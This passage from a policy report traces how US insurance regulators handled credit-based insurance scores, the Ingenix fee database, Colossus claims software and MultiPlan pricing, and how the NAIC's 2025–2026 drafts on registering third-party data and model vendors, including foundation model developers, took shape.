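Pamela Jones Harbour (2007), one of the FTC's five commissioners, dissented from the car insurance report. She praised the staff but doubted the integrity of the data and therefore any conclusions drawn from it. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other consumer groups complained that insurers had handpicked the information. Birny Birnbaum called the report "simply advocacy for insurers".

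The insurers had less control over the data than "handpicked" suggests. EPIC's sample was drawn randomly from each company's policies, and the FTC weighted the results to match car owners nationally. The FTC could also use the separate claims database to catch insurers that misreported claims. It had obtained those records from the vendor, ChoicePoint, under two compulsory orders, but had not used its legal powers on the insurers.

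The insurers could still choose whether to take part. If scores worked badly at a company that stayed out, neither the weights nor the database check would have revealed it. Two participating insurers also left out subsidiaries that sold to high-risk drivers. The agency reran its models on the riskiest fifth of its sample and got similar results, but that fifth came from the same five companies.

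### The homeowners study

For home insurance, the FTC decided in May 2008 to compel insurers to supply the data. The Center for Economic Justice (2008), Birnbaum's group, welcomed the decision and saw no need to rely on insurers' cooperation. Insurers had proposed an alternative, and David Snyder of the American Insurance Association said in Insurance Journal (2008) that compulsion did not ease their concerns about protecting "massive amounts of consumer data".

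In December 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sent orders to the nine largest home insurers. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2008) gave Allstate until April 24, 2009 to respond. The agency revised the orders in March 2009 and later approved another way for insurers to supply customer information.

According to Jesse Leary's *FTC Studies of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2010), the orders required each company to supply anonymized data on every policy in force between July 2004 and June 2007 for an owner-occupied, single-family home. The FTC, not the insurers, would choose which policies to study. It also asked for recent quotes and applications, which the car insurance study had lacked, because they could help show what happened to people who never became customers.

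The orders resolved the main objection to the earlier study but made the work harder. Leary, an FTC economist, noted that consultants had put the car insurers' records into a common format and built the measures of local risk. The agency now had to do both itself. The period also included Hurricane Katrina, whose claims could easily hide any effect of credit.

In 2007 the agency expected to report on home insurance in early 2008. In 2010 Leary said the study was still underway, and the agency does not appear to have published the results since, even though it had the legal power to demand data.

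Outsiders can study prices more easily than claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) estimated that a low credit score adds $1,996 a year, or 99 percent, to the typical homeowner's premium. To judge whether such a difference is justified, outsiders would need recent claims data from the same kinds of customers.

### One driver's score and the next version

Outcome tests deal with averages. In the FTC's data, drivers with the lowest tenth of scores had about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so most of them had none in a given year. One year of a driver's claims therefore cannot prove whether that driver's score was right or too low.

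A score can also pass such a test despite a serious fault. If a vendor's software wrongly counted medical debts for 1 percent of customers, scores would still predict claims well for the other 99 percent. To find the fault, a tester would need the affected customers' credit records and either the formula or a way to rerun the score with one entry changed.

A credit-based score can be hard to explain even when its formula is known. In the FTC's baseline score, one factor counted a late payment on a certain kind of account in the driver's favor, compared with a clean record there. Other factors penalized late payments in general, and this one offset some of that penalty because late payments on that kind of account predicted fewer claims than late payments on other kinds.

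The results also apply to a particular version of a scoring formula. The agency published its findings seven years after the date of the credit records it used, and a vendor could have changed its formula many times by then. Testing a new version doesn't always require waiting for new claims, because the vendor can run it on archived credit records and compare the scores with claims that insurers have already paid. The agency obtained its ChoicePoint scores by having archived records scored this way. But this method requires the vendor's cooperation, and a good result on old claims does not guarantee one on future customers.

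Few insurers could repeat these tests with only their own records. An insurer with 2,000 cars would have 200 in each tenth of the scores. At the rates the FTC found, it could expect three or four injury liability claims a year from the lowest tenth and one or two from the highest, and chance could easily hide that difference. The FTC's sample was much larger, but it included few African American drivers with scores in the second-highest tenth, so one very large claim distorted the estimate of their comprehensive coverage costs. It did not distort the estimate for all drivers in that tenth.

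## Two disputed claims tools and who paid

Credit scores affect what customers pay for insurance, but insurers also buy tools that affect what they pay out on claims. A patient or injured driver who thinks a payment was too low can claim a specific amount. Disputes over two of these tools, the Ingenix database of doctors' fees and the injury claims software Colossus, led to settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers, including the one that owned Ingenix, paid almost all the money on public record.

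### How Ingenix set a ceiling on doctors' fees

Most American health plans agree on prices with a network of doctors. Plans that also cover doctors outside the network often promise to pay 80 or 90 percent of the "usual and customary rate", meaning roughly what doctors in the area charge for the same service. The doctor can bill the patient for the rest.

Most insurers took the usual rate from Ingenix, according to Lacewell, Dering and colleagues (2009), in *The Consumer Reimbursement System Is Code Blue*, a report from the New York attorney general's office. Ingenix belonged to UnitedHealth, the country's second-largest health insurer, which had bought two independent databases of doctors' charges in 1998 and combined them. The system worked as follows:

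1. Insurers sent Ingenix the charges that doctors had billed them.
2. Ingenix pooled the charges by service and area and ranked them.
3. It sold insurers a schedule of charges at various percentiles. If the 80th percentile for an office visit was $100, then 80 percent of the bills were for $100 or less.
4. The insurer used a figure from the schedule as the most it would recognize when it calculated its share.

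In 2007, Ingenix's 80th percentile for one common type of office visit in Manhattan was $160. The attorney general's staff calculated that it should have been $185. If a doctor charged $185 and the plan covered 80 percent of the usual rate, the insurer would have paid $128 using Ingenix's figure, and the patient would have owed $57. Using the staff's figure would have raised the insurer's payment to $148 and lowered the patient's share to $37.

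### What the investigators found

The attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, announced an industry-wide investigation in February 2008 and sent subpoenas to 16 insurers. His staff objected first to the conflict of interest. UnitedHealth paid out-of-network claims through its other subsidiaries, so it saved money when Ingenix's figures were low. The other insurers that supplied data had the same incentive. Lacewell and colleagues also concluded that Ingenix made little or no effort to check the data it received, and that its statistical methods tended to push rates down.

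To measure the effect, the staff built a database from more than a million bills for office visits in five New York counties between 2004 and 2007, and compared its 80th percentiles with Ingenix's. In Manhattan, Ingenix's 2007 figures were up to 20 percent lower than the staff's, with no difference for the most complex consultations. In Erie County, which includes Buffalo, they were 6 to 28 percent lower, depending on the type of visit and the ZIP code.

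The Erie comparison is rough because the staff used one blended rate for the county, while Ingenix's figures varied within it. The test also could not separate the effect of Ingenix's methods from the effect of insurers' bad data. The staff estimated that Americans had lost at least hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years, but they extrapolated from office visits in one state.

The US Senate's commerce committee also investigated, and questioned the chief executives of UnitedHealth and Ingenix at a hearing in March 2009, recorded in *Deceptive Health Insurance Industry Practices* (2009). Its staff published a report that June. According to a press account in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Database Takes Patients for Billions, Study Finds*, the staff concluded that insurers had deliberately skewed the data they submitted, and estimated that this cost consumers billions of dollars.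 If the staff were right about the data, the companies that used the database had helped to create its faults.

KFF Health News' *Insurers Underpaid 'Billions' In Health Claims* reports that Ingenix replied that it did not set actual rates. This was true in a narrow sense, since each insurer decided how to use the schedules and what to promise its customers. Some of those promises were themselves misleading. None of the plan documents that New York examined disclosed that UnitedHealth ran the database, and many credited the data to a trade association that had not existed since 2003. The head of litigation at one national insurer eventually answered "I don't know" when the state's lawyers asked what the insurer's policy wording on these payments meant.

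### What the owner and the users paid

Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth inks $50M settlement with NY over Ingenix charges* reports that UnitedHealth settled with New York in January 2009 without admitting wrongdoing, and that the state did not sue any of the insurers it had subpoenaed. Days later, UnitedHealth settled a class action with the American Medical Association and two state medical associations, according to The Hospitalist. MDedge reports the terms for Aetna, which had used the database but did not own it.

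| Company | Relation to Ingenix | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Owner and user | Close the database; pay $50 million toward a new one and $350 million to settle the class action |
| Aetna | User | Switch to the new database; pay $20 million toward it over five years, and $5.1 million for students' out-of-network claims |
| Cigna and WellPoint | Users | Stop using the database |

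About a dozen insurers settled with the state. Fierce Healthcare's *New York AG Cuomo Announces Historic Nationwide Reform* puts the money for the new system at almost $100 million, so companies other than UnitedHealth supplied nearly half. The $350 million does not show what a vendor with no insurance business would have paid, because UnitedHealth owned the vendor and was also a large user that had saved money on its own claims.

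The new database went to FAIR Health, an independent nonprofit that worked with a research network based at Syracuse University. FAIR Health took over Ingenix's data, which removed the conflict of interest in the database's ownership. UnitedHealth, Aetna, Cigna and others had to use FAIR Health's figures for at least five years, but they had no obligation to continue after that.

### How insurers tuned Colossus

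Someone hurt in a car accident can usually claim for medical bills and lost wages, and also for general damages, which cover pain and other non-financial harm. Colossus is a program that estimates general damages. The Government Insurance Office of Australia developed it, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) licensed it to American insurers from the early 1990s.

The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes in detail how Allstate used the program. An adjuster enters the injury, the treatment and the prognosis. The program applies about 10,000 rules to assign severity points, which run from zero to hundreds of thousands, and a curve converts the points into a dollar range. The adjuster enters the medical bills, the lost wages and the claimant's share of the blame by hand, and the program adds or subtracts them without evaluating them.

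CSC supplied the rules, but the curve depended on Allstate's own settlements. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate checked the curve in each of its 119 regions against recent claims, a process called tuning. The main measure was:

payment rate = total paid on the claims / total that Colossus recommended

Under the procedure it agreed to in 2010, Allstate aims for a rate close to 1.00 and generally adjusts the curve when the rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02. CSC analyzes the data and recommends changes, and Allstate decides whether to make them.

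The choice of which claims to count can change the result. Suppose Colossus recommended $10,000 for each of 100 claims and Allstate paid $1,030,000 in total. The payment rate is 1.03, so the curve should normally rise. If a manager removes five claims that settled for $16,000 each, the other 95 cost $950,000, the rate is exactly 1.00, and the curve does not change. The removal is proper if something outside the program, such as a driver's outrageous conduct, explains the five large payments. Otherwise, removing them keeps future offers too low.

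Tuning also compares the program with the insurer's own past settlements. If low recommendations led adjusters to settle for less, the next tuning would treat those settlements as the going rate. A payment rate of 1.00 therefore shows that Allstate paid about what Colossus recommended, but not that the amount was fair.

### The examination of Allstate

In March 2009, Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining Allstate's injury claims. It was the first multistate examination of a national car and home insurer to focus on claims software. The examiners reviewed more than a million pages, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees and obtained data on nearly two million claims. CSC also demonstrated the program, Colossus, to them at its offices in Austin. Steve Nachman, a New York regulator, said Colossus had been a "black box to regulators" (Hemenway 2010, *Allstate's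 Use of Colossus Cleared*).

The regulators found that Allstate's managers needed to supervise the tuning more closely, but they did not find institutional underpayment. Nachman said the company's use of Colossus had not always allowed for regional differences or reflected recent settlements. According to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay $10M to states in claims handling settlement*, the examiners saw "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. The formal agreement is milder and reports no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection or tuning.

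The regulators had planned a third phase in which examiners could review individual claim files, but decided it was unnecessary. They therefore made no finding on whether Allstate had paid any particular person enough.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, as Insurance Journal reported. The four lead states received $50,000 each for their expenses, and the signatories divided the rest according to Allstate's car liability premiums in each state. The money was meant for training regulators to examine claims software, and none of it went to claimants. Allstate neither admitted nor denied fault, but it accepted several conditions:

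- It would tell claimants that it might use Colossus.
- It would follow written rules for choosing claims and tuning the program, and audit its compliance.
- It would not make adjusters settle solely on the program's figure, or reward them for settling above or below it.
- It would record its reasons whenever it declined an update from CSC.
- It would pay for annual compliance reviews by the regulators, the last by the end of 2015.

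### The class action over Colossus

Claimants sought money separately. In February 2005, Georgia Hensley filed a class action in Arkansas against CSC and many insurers, alleging that they had conspired to use Colossus to undervalue injuries. The injury claims were made under coverage that drivers buy for themselves in case the person who hits them has too little insurance or none.

Many of the insurers settled. Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million* adds up the proposed and approved settlements, the largest of which provided over $215 million for Hartford's claimants. The claimants' lead lawyer could collect more than $65 million across the cases. The insurers admitted using Colossus but denied the allegations, and said they settled to avoid the cost of litigation. No court decided whether they had underpaid anyone in these cases, and the size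 of the settlements doesn't prove they had.

CSC reached its own settlement in 2009. According to *Preliminary Approval in Action Against Computer Sciences*, an announcement by the claimants' law firm, Nix Patterson, CSC agreed to change how it marketed and supported the program and to disclose publicly what the program did. The announcement mentions no payment and notes that CSC makes the product "but does not write insurance".

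### Why the vendor's role gave insurers little protection

Allstate controlled the part of Colossus that converted an injury into a dollar amount, whereas GEICO could not change the formula behind Ajene Edo's credit score. Allstate therefore had to answer for how it chose the claims used to set those amounts and when it adjusted them. The examiners did not trace any problem to CSC's rules. If they had found, for example, that a rule gave too few points to a common neck injury, Allstate could have argued more convincingly that the vendor was at fault, but it would still have had to explain why its adjusters relied on the result.

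Insurers that used Ingenix had less control over the tool, because Ingenix pooled the data and did the statistics. But the insurers supplied the charges, decided how to apply the schedules and wrote the promises to customers. An insurer could know that its own submissions were incomplete without knowing what its competitors had sent. Patients could not see any of this. With Colossus, Allstate and CSC both had access to the tuning data, while claimants often did not know the insurer was using the program.

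These settlements did not test in court whether an insurer can defend itself by saying that a vendor built the tool. The insurers that settled still paid or changed their methods. Lacewell and colleagues wrote that the fault "cannot be laid on Ingenix alone", because every insurer that used the figures had benefited from them. That reasoning would apply to any deployer that saves money when a vendor's model errs, but less well to one that loses money from the error along with its customers.

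There is also no public sign that any insurer recovered its losses from Ingenix or CSC, though companies can settle such matters privately. Allstate's agreement barred it from claiming the $10 million on its own insurance but did not address whether it could recover the money from CSC. An insurer that had skewed its data or tuned the program badly would have had a weak case against the vendor, even without the liability limits now common in AI contracts. A company that fine-tunes a foundation model on its own past decisions would have a similar problem, because it chooses the examples much as Allstate chose its settlements.

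### MultiPlan and the argument over settings

Cigna was required to use FAIR Health until early 2015. On April 1 that year, it began using MultiPlan (now called Claritev), whose Data iSight algorithm tends to produce lower payments. By 2018, hundreds of insurers and plan administrators had contracts with MultiPlan. The algorithm calculates a price from the cost of providing the service and the median payment for similar services. Insurers can override it, for instance by setting a ceiling or paying a fixed percentage of the Medicare rate.

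MultiPlan also negotiates for insurers, and a doctor who accepts its offer gives up the right to bill the patient for the rest. The loss therefore falls on the doctor, whereas with Ingenix it usually fell on the patient. Doctors and other providers sued, alleging that insurers had used MultiPlan to fix prices.

In June 2025, Kennelly, a federal judge in Chicago, issued the main ruling so far in *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (Kennelly, 2025). The ruling allowed the antitrust and consumer protection claims to proceed and dismissed those for unjust enrichment. It does not establish that anyone fixed prices, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

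Kennelly rejected the theory that MultiPlan competes with the insurers in paying for out-of-network care. But he let the providers pursue a "hub-and-spokes" theory, in which competitors reach an agreement through a central company. For that theory, they had to allege more than the insurers' use of the same tool. Kennelly accepted, among other things, that an insurer acting alone would risk losing customers by paying doctors too little, which made an agreement more plausible.

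The insurers replied that each chose its own settings and could depart from MultiPlan's figure. Insurers had once defended ISO's advisory rates in much the same way. Kennelly answered that the settings might not differ much, because MultiPlan's own paper described typical overrides, such as never paying more than 250 percent of the Medicare rate for hospital stays. He added that even if every price differed, an agreement to keep prices within a range below the market would still be price fixing. A contract also barred Aetna from reducing a price that MultiPlan had negotiated on its behalf.

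Allstate's control over tuning made it responsible for the results, while the health insurers cite their control over the settings as evidence that they acted independently. If that argument succeeds, it may defeat the collusion charge, but each insurer will find it harder to blame MultiPlan for the low payments it made.

Other judges have been less receptive to such claims. In New York, Judge Gonzalez dismissed an anesthesiologist group's suit, reasoning that lower payments are not unlawful in themselves and that the group had to show "something more". The group had appealed by July 2025, according to BenefitsPRO's *The MultiPlan MDL* (2025). A California state judge ruled in 2024 that out-of-network care has no price for insurers to fix, a view Kennelly expressly rejected.

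The litigation is still growing. *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) describes a July 2026 complaint against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators. The complaint alleges that the effects of the alleged cartel reached insurers that had never used MultiPlan. If a court accepts this claim, the damages could extend well beyond the payments MultiPlan calculated.

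## Insurance regulators and the makers of models, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, an American car or home insurer's rate filing could include a statistical model with dozens of variables, some of them scores from other firms' models. Each state had to review these filings with its own staff. If 40 insurers each filed the same vendor's roof-condition score in 30 states, the states would receive 1,200 filings containing that vendor's model, and a small insurance department might have nobody who could evaluate it.

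States were still short of reviewers in August 2026, when Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, told a data vendor that the industry and its vendors had a significant number of staff that the states lacked, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Between 2020 and 2026, the states first shared expertise, then told insurers what to get from their vendors, and finally proposed dealing with the vendors directly.

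### A common way to review models

In 2020 a group of actuaries from state insurance departments completed an NAIC white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It deals mainly with generalized linear models, which estimate how each characteristic of a customer changes expected claims when the other characteristics stay the same. The white paper lists the information a regulator may need and assigns each item to one of four levels. A reviewer needs the first-level items, which include the model's type, data and variables, to begin the review. The fourth-level items are the most detailed, and the reviewer asks for them only if earlier answers leave a concern unresolved.

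Insurers often use a vendor's score as an input to their own models. In that case, the reviewer should find out who made the score, which version the insurer used, and whether the state has already reviewed it. The white paper gave regulators better questions to ask, but it was guidance and gave them no new power over the vendor.

The NAIC also set up its own team of specialists to review models for states that ask. The team gives technical advice, and each state still decides whether a filing meets its law. A small department therefore doesn't need to hire a statistician, but it has to understand the advice well enough to defend a decision based on it.

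### The 2023 bulletin and vendors

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*. A state regulator can issue it to explain how existing insurance law applies to AI. It expects an insurer to have a written program for governing its AI systems, including those it buys. For vendors' systems and data, the program should cover:

- due diligence on the vendor and its product, so that decisions based on the product meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer;
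- contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive an auditor's report, and that oblige the vendor to cooperate when a regulator investigates how the insurer uses the product;
- use of those rights to check that the vendor is keeping to the contract.

The bulletin calls for the contract terms only where they are appropriate and available. A large insurer can probably get them from a small vendor that depends on its business, but a small insurer that has to accept an AI developer's standard terms probably can't. The bulletin does not call for the small insurer to stop using the product.

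By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In those states, a regulator who wants a vendor's documents can cite the bulletin's expectations of the insurer, but the vendor's duty to cooperate comes from its contract.

### Colorado and New York on secret models

Colorado and New York were stricter about insurers that cite a vendor's secrecy. In 2021 Colorado passed a law against using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The state applied its governance rule to life insurers from late 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of the data and models the rule covers and document how they select and oversee vendors. They remain responsible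 for complying with the rule when a vendor supplies the model.

In Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services said it expects an insurer to check whether its underwriting or pricing disproportionately affects a protected group, then whether there is a legitimate explanation, and then whether a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose. The insurer cannot simply accept a vendor's assurance that a product does not discriminate, or cite the vendor's proprietary algorithm to justify giving a customer vague reasons for a refusal or a higher price. The state legislators' model act of 2002 was more lenient because it let insurers pass on a vendor's standard explanations.

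Neither state's rules give the insurer a right to inspect the model. If the vendor refuses an inspection, the insurer must either show in some other way that its decisions comply, perhaps by testing the outputs, or stop using the model.

### From compulsory registration to a voluntary registry

Regulators still had no consistent way to extend their oversight to model vendors. In October 2025 Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chaired an NAIC working group on outside data and models, agreed to draft a framework with three other states. Its main goal was to give regulators access to the models so they could oversee how insurers used them, according to NOLHGA (2025), the organization of state funds that protect customers of failed life and health insurers.

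The group released its first draft on December 9. The draft would have required vendors to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. It covered any insurance function that directly affects consumers, and the working group had considered including claims, marketing and fraud detection.

Trade groups replied by February 6, 2026, in a round that brought the working group 23 letters. Gyger and Bayerle (2026) wrote for the life insurers in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, which the NAIC published with letters from health insurers, property insurers and technology firms. On March 23, the working group reached a consensus to build a registry focused on governance and to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). It released a new draft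 on July 8, after closed sessions for regulators on April 9 and June 29.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Outside data and models with a direct effect on consumers | Data and models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance |
| Registration | Compulsory before use | Voluntary, through one registry at the NAIC |
| Yearly attestation by the vendor | Yes | Yes |
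| Insurer's responsibility | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Eleven more letters arrived by August. In Lapham's summary, they objected to the attestation, the weak protection of vendors' secrets, the lack of an objective definition of a material change, and the duplication of existing state reviews. They also questioned whether registration was really voluntary. He hoped to have a revised framework ready for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, but warned that this depended on progress.

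NAIC's *2026 Charges*, the working group's public page, lists a one-hour session at that meeting on November 16 and records no vote, so the July draft is best read as a proposal. NAIC adoption alone would not bind vendors, because the NAIC cannot legislate and some states would need new statutes to carry out the framework.

### What the July draft asks of vendors

Under the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a vendor that registers discloses its ownership, responsible officers and governance program to the NAIC, and lists the insurers that have bought its data or models. It should also document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. Regulators in participating states could then see which vendors supply insurers in their state.

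By registering, the vendor also commits to respond within set times when a regulator asks about a product. The regulator can request validation results, any tests for bias, change logs and other information it reasonably needs to evaluate an insurer's filing. This is closer to the old licensing of rating bureaus than to the arrangement for credit scores, although the draft does not provide for periodic examinations.

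Once a year, a senior leader with technical expertise and authority over the vendor's governance must attest that the governance program is in place and effective. The leader must also attest that the data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for pricing or underwriting.

Vendors must also report material changes, including the withdrawal of a model, without waiting for the next attestation. The draft does not define "material". Florida's hurricane commission can set a numerical limit because every model it accepts produces an expected loss for each ZIP Code, but a model that summarizes inspection reports produces no comparable figure.

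Changes outside a model can also affect how it performs. At an NAIC meeting in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, described tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much computation in simulated cyberattacks. Performance improved by 59 percent with no retraining, according to the meeting materials from NAIC (2026). Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. A vendor could truthfully report no change to its model even though an insurer's system behaved differently because the insurer had given it more time or better tools.

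### What stays with the insurer

The draft leaves insurers with five duties:

1. Assess whether the model suits their own data and the use they intend to make of it.
2. Validate, test and monitor the model themselves.
3. Make sure that any data from a vendor is complete, accurate and appropriate enough for its purpose.
4. Comply with the laws on pricing, underwriting, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination.
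5. Maintain contracts that give the insurer and the regulator access to necessary information about the model or data.

The fifth duty goes beyond the 2023 bulletin, which asked for such terms only where they were available. The property insurers' trade association, APCIA, had objected to similar wording in the December draft, arguing that existing law did not require many insurers to have contracts giving regulators access. APCIA also asked whether the insurer or the regulator would decide what access was "necessary". The July draft still does not specify who decides, and an insurer would need this settled before negotiating with a vendor.

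The Committee of Annuity Insurers, whose 33 members write about 80 percent of American annuity business, argued that if regulators were going to evaluate vendors, insurers should be able to rely on those evaluations. AHIP, the health insurers' association, asked whether an approved vendor would become accountable for complying with insurance law. Lapham replied in July that registration did not replace an insurer's own diligence.

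The insurers had a fair point about paying twice for similar work. Florida's insurers can rely on the state's review of hurricane models, in which specialists have examined the code. But the July draft does not provide for such an examination, so an insurer that relied on a vendor's registration might be relying on documents nobody had checked.

### How voluntary registration would be

A vendor could avoid the yearly attestation by declining to register, but it might still have to answer the regulator's questions. If an insurer uses its model, the model must be filed with the state, either as part of the insurer's filing or separately, as the regulator requests. The vendor must supply the same information an insurer would have to supply about its own model. If the vendor withholds it, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the model for any property or casualty product in the state.

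The effect would differ between vendors. A firm that sells roof scores only to insurers could lose its entire market in a state, so it would have little choice but to answer. A large AI developer might lose only a few of its many customers. If either refused, the insurers using its model would have to replace it, and perhaps refile their prices, even though they could not control the refusal.

The threat also depends on state law. Life, health and property insurers questioned whether regulators had authority over firms that sell no insurance. The July draft acknowledges that some states can evaluate only an insurer's rates. In those states, the vendor's material would count as part of the insurer's filing, and the insurer would have to show that the model produces sound rates.

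Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute, a consumer group, asked what would persuade vendors to register. Lapham expected pressure from insurers, which might prefer registered vendors. Eversman then asked why the states did not make registration mandatory if it helped both regulators and insurers. The minutes record no answer. The most likely reason is legal, since compulsory registration would need clearer statutory authority than a voluntary scheme.

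On behalf of the life insurers, Gyger and Bayerle had proposed a milder approach, with optional recognition for vendors whose AI policies met good standards and no judgment on individual models. Insurers could still buy from vendors that had not sought recognition. Gyger and Bayerle argued that the 2023 bulletin already gave insurers adequate guidance, and that smaller insurers had too little leverage to make vendors register. The July draft adopted voluntary registration but kept the duty to file the model and the possibility of a ban.

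### The vendors' case

ZestyAI, which sells property analytics to insurers, supported most of the July draft. Its representative, Bryan Rehor, told the working group in August that a single registry would improve on the current mix of state rules. He also favored filing directly with regulators, because that would give them complete access while protecting the vendor's method. The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology firms, reported in February that more than half the states already let outside vendors file models that insurers use for personal insurance.

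Rehor objected to the second part of the attestation. Suppose a vendor sells a roof score that one insurer uses for discounts and another uses to cancel policies in a state that forbids that use. The vendor's officer would have attested that the model complied with the law everywhere, but the second insurer's decision would make the attestation false. Rehor offered to attest that the product was compliant as licensed. Chou agreed that insurers had their own responsibility but still wanted vendors to sign for what they had built, because the states lacked the staff to check everything.

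Rehor's version seems fairer because it covers only what the vendor controls. But it would give the regulator less information, since a score's legality often depends on its use. The draft sets no specific penalty for a false attestation, so its practical effect would depend on whether another law imposed consequences for one.

Confidentiality was the second difficulty. The NAIC is not subject to public records laws, but the states are, and their protections for confidential material vary. The NAIC would pass such material only to states with the authority to keep it confidential. Rehor wanted vendors to have no filing duty in any state that protected their material less than it protected insurers'. That would shield trade secrets, but regulators in some states with strong public records laws would see less than regulators elsewhere until legislators changed the law.

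He also asked regulators to apply a materiality threshold, give written notice and allow time to correct a problem before banning a model statewide. These safeguards seem reasonable for insurers too, since a sudden ban could disrupt everyone who uses the model.

Small vendors worried more about cost. The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include more than 120 startups and developers, argued in February that compliance costs would be no lower for smaller firms. If registration and its paperwork cost $100,000 a year, that would be 5 percent of revenue for a firm with $2 million in sales and 0.05 percent for one with $200 million. The council predicted that small firms would leave the market and that insurers would come to depend on a few very large vendors. The July draft eased the burden by covering fewer products and offering a single registry, but it has no exemption for small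 vendors.

The council proposed instead to exempt vendors with certain outside certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Those standards mainly concern how a firm protects information, so a vendor could meet them and still sell a score that predicted claims badly.

A representative of NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, said in August that its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. She recommended first identifying which state procedures already worked. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, replied that the project had begun because insurers and vendors had complained about the lack of uniform rules. NAMIC also mentioned that Arizona had recently created a category for data and model vendors, similar to the one for advisory organizations. If more states create their own categories, vendors may come to prefer a national framework they now find burdensome.

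### Whether to exempt general-purpose models

In February, AHIP asked the NAIC to exempt providers of general-purpose models, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. It expected that these providers would not want to register with states and that health plans would lose access to widely used technology. Gyger and Bayerle similarly predicted that firms selling general technology might stop offering it to insurers.

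APCIA warned that the makers of the most advanced models were unlikely to register under rules for a single industry. Several of its members wanted to limit the framework to predictive models built for insurance. APCIA added that many vendors build on technology they do not control and cannot fully document, so a firm selling an insurance product might be unable to comply.

These warnings are plausible, because insurance is probably a small part of a large developer's business. But they are forecasts by companies that wanted looser rules, and APCIA's letter cites its members' concerns but quotes no developer. A developer that already publishes documentation might not mind putting it in a registry, though it would have more reason to resist an open-ended duty to answer questions from dozens of state regulators.

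The health insurers did not all want the same thing. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked the NAIC to define "model" as an AI system, expressly including large language models, that generates original output influencing insurance decisions. The definition would have excluded traditional statistical and actuarial methods. The association argued that AI systems are harder to explain and may influence decisions less transparently. It also wanted developers to give insurers standardized disclosures and tell them about concerns regulators had raised.

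The American InsurTech Council's list of exemptions included vendors that serve several industries and get less than a quarter of their revenue from insurance. This exemption would probably cover the large AI developers. It could also cover a credit bureau that earned most of its money from lenders, even if its insurance scores affected millions of premiums, so a vendor's share of revenue from insurance is a poor guide to how much its product matters to policyholders.

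Imsirovic's August presentation supplied an argument against a broad exemption, though he did not address the proposal. He pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same vendor, model or cloud provider, so one weakness could affect many of them at once. Each insurer can see only its own dependence. Regulators are better placed to notice the shared dependence, but only if they know which insurers use which model. Exempting the most widely used models would leave the largest gap in that information.

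The July draft contains no express exemption, and its definitions leave the position of a foundation model unclear. Three invented cases show why:

- A startup sells insurers a tool that recommends which homes to insure, and the tool runs on a foundation model. The startup is clearly an underwriting model vendor and would have to document the tool's limitations and validation. The foundation model's developer did not design its model for underwriting and may fall outside the definition.
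- An insurer has a foundation model read roof photographs and puts the results into its pricing formula. The draft's definition of pricing data includes the output of other vendors' models. The developer might therefore count as a data vendor, although it has never compiled any insurance data.
- An insurer writes its own instructions for a general chatbot and asks it to recommend accepting or refusing applicants. The developer sold nothing designed for this purpose, so the insurer may be the only party with duties under the draft.

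In the first case, the startup's answers to the regulator could be no better than the information the developer had given it. Lapham told the July meeting that the definitions cover chains of models, but the draft does not specify how far up the chain a regulator would direct questions.

### Who would check the documents

A registry of documents helps only if someone reads them critically. At the July meeting, Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer at Faegre Drinker, asked whether the NAIC would judge the quality of a vendor's governance or just confirm that the documents were in the registry. Lapham said the group had not settled how much of this work states would be comfortable giving to NAIC staff. Anthony Habayeb of the AI governance firm Monitaur thought the draft described a repository more than a review process, and Lapham agreed.

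According to NAIC's minutes, Eric Ellsworth of the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook asked about data firms that have little insurance experience and might hold a great deal of personal information without documentation or controls. Lapham assumed that such a firm could not register without them, but acknowledged that the draft did not address the point. Ellsworth also asked whether vendors and insurers would have to test their systems together and plan for failures. He said that when something goes wrong between two companies' systems, the consumer often bears the consequences. A vendor's model and an insurer's software could each pass its own tests and still produce wrong prices if they recorded missing data differently.

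A Maryland regulator asked whether one state would see the answers a vendor had given another. Lapham wasn't sure the framework provided for that. Without such sharing, 30 states could ask the same vendor the same question, and if one found a fault, the others might not learn of it.

The Committee of Annuity Insurers proposed a central body with expert staff, whose approval every member state would recognize. Its example was the Interstate Compact, which has 46 member states and nearly 100 uniform standards for insurance products. Such a body could hire specialists that few states can afford on their own, but it would need legislation in each state, and a mistaken approval would apply in every member state.

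### The pilot of the AI evaluation tool

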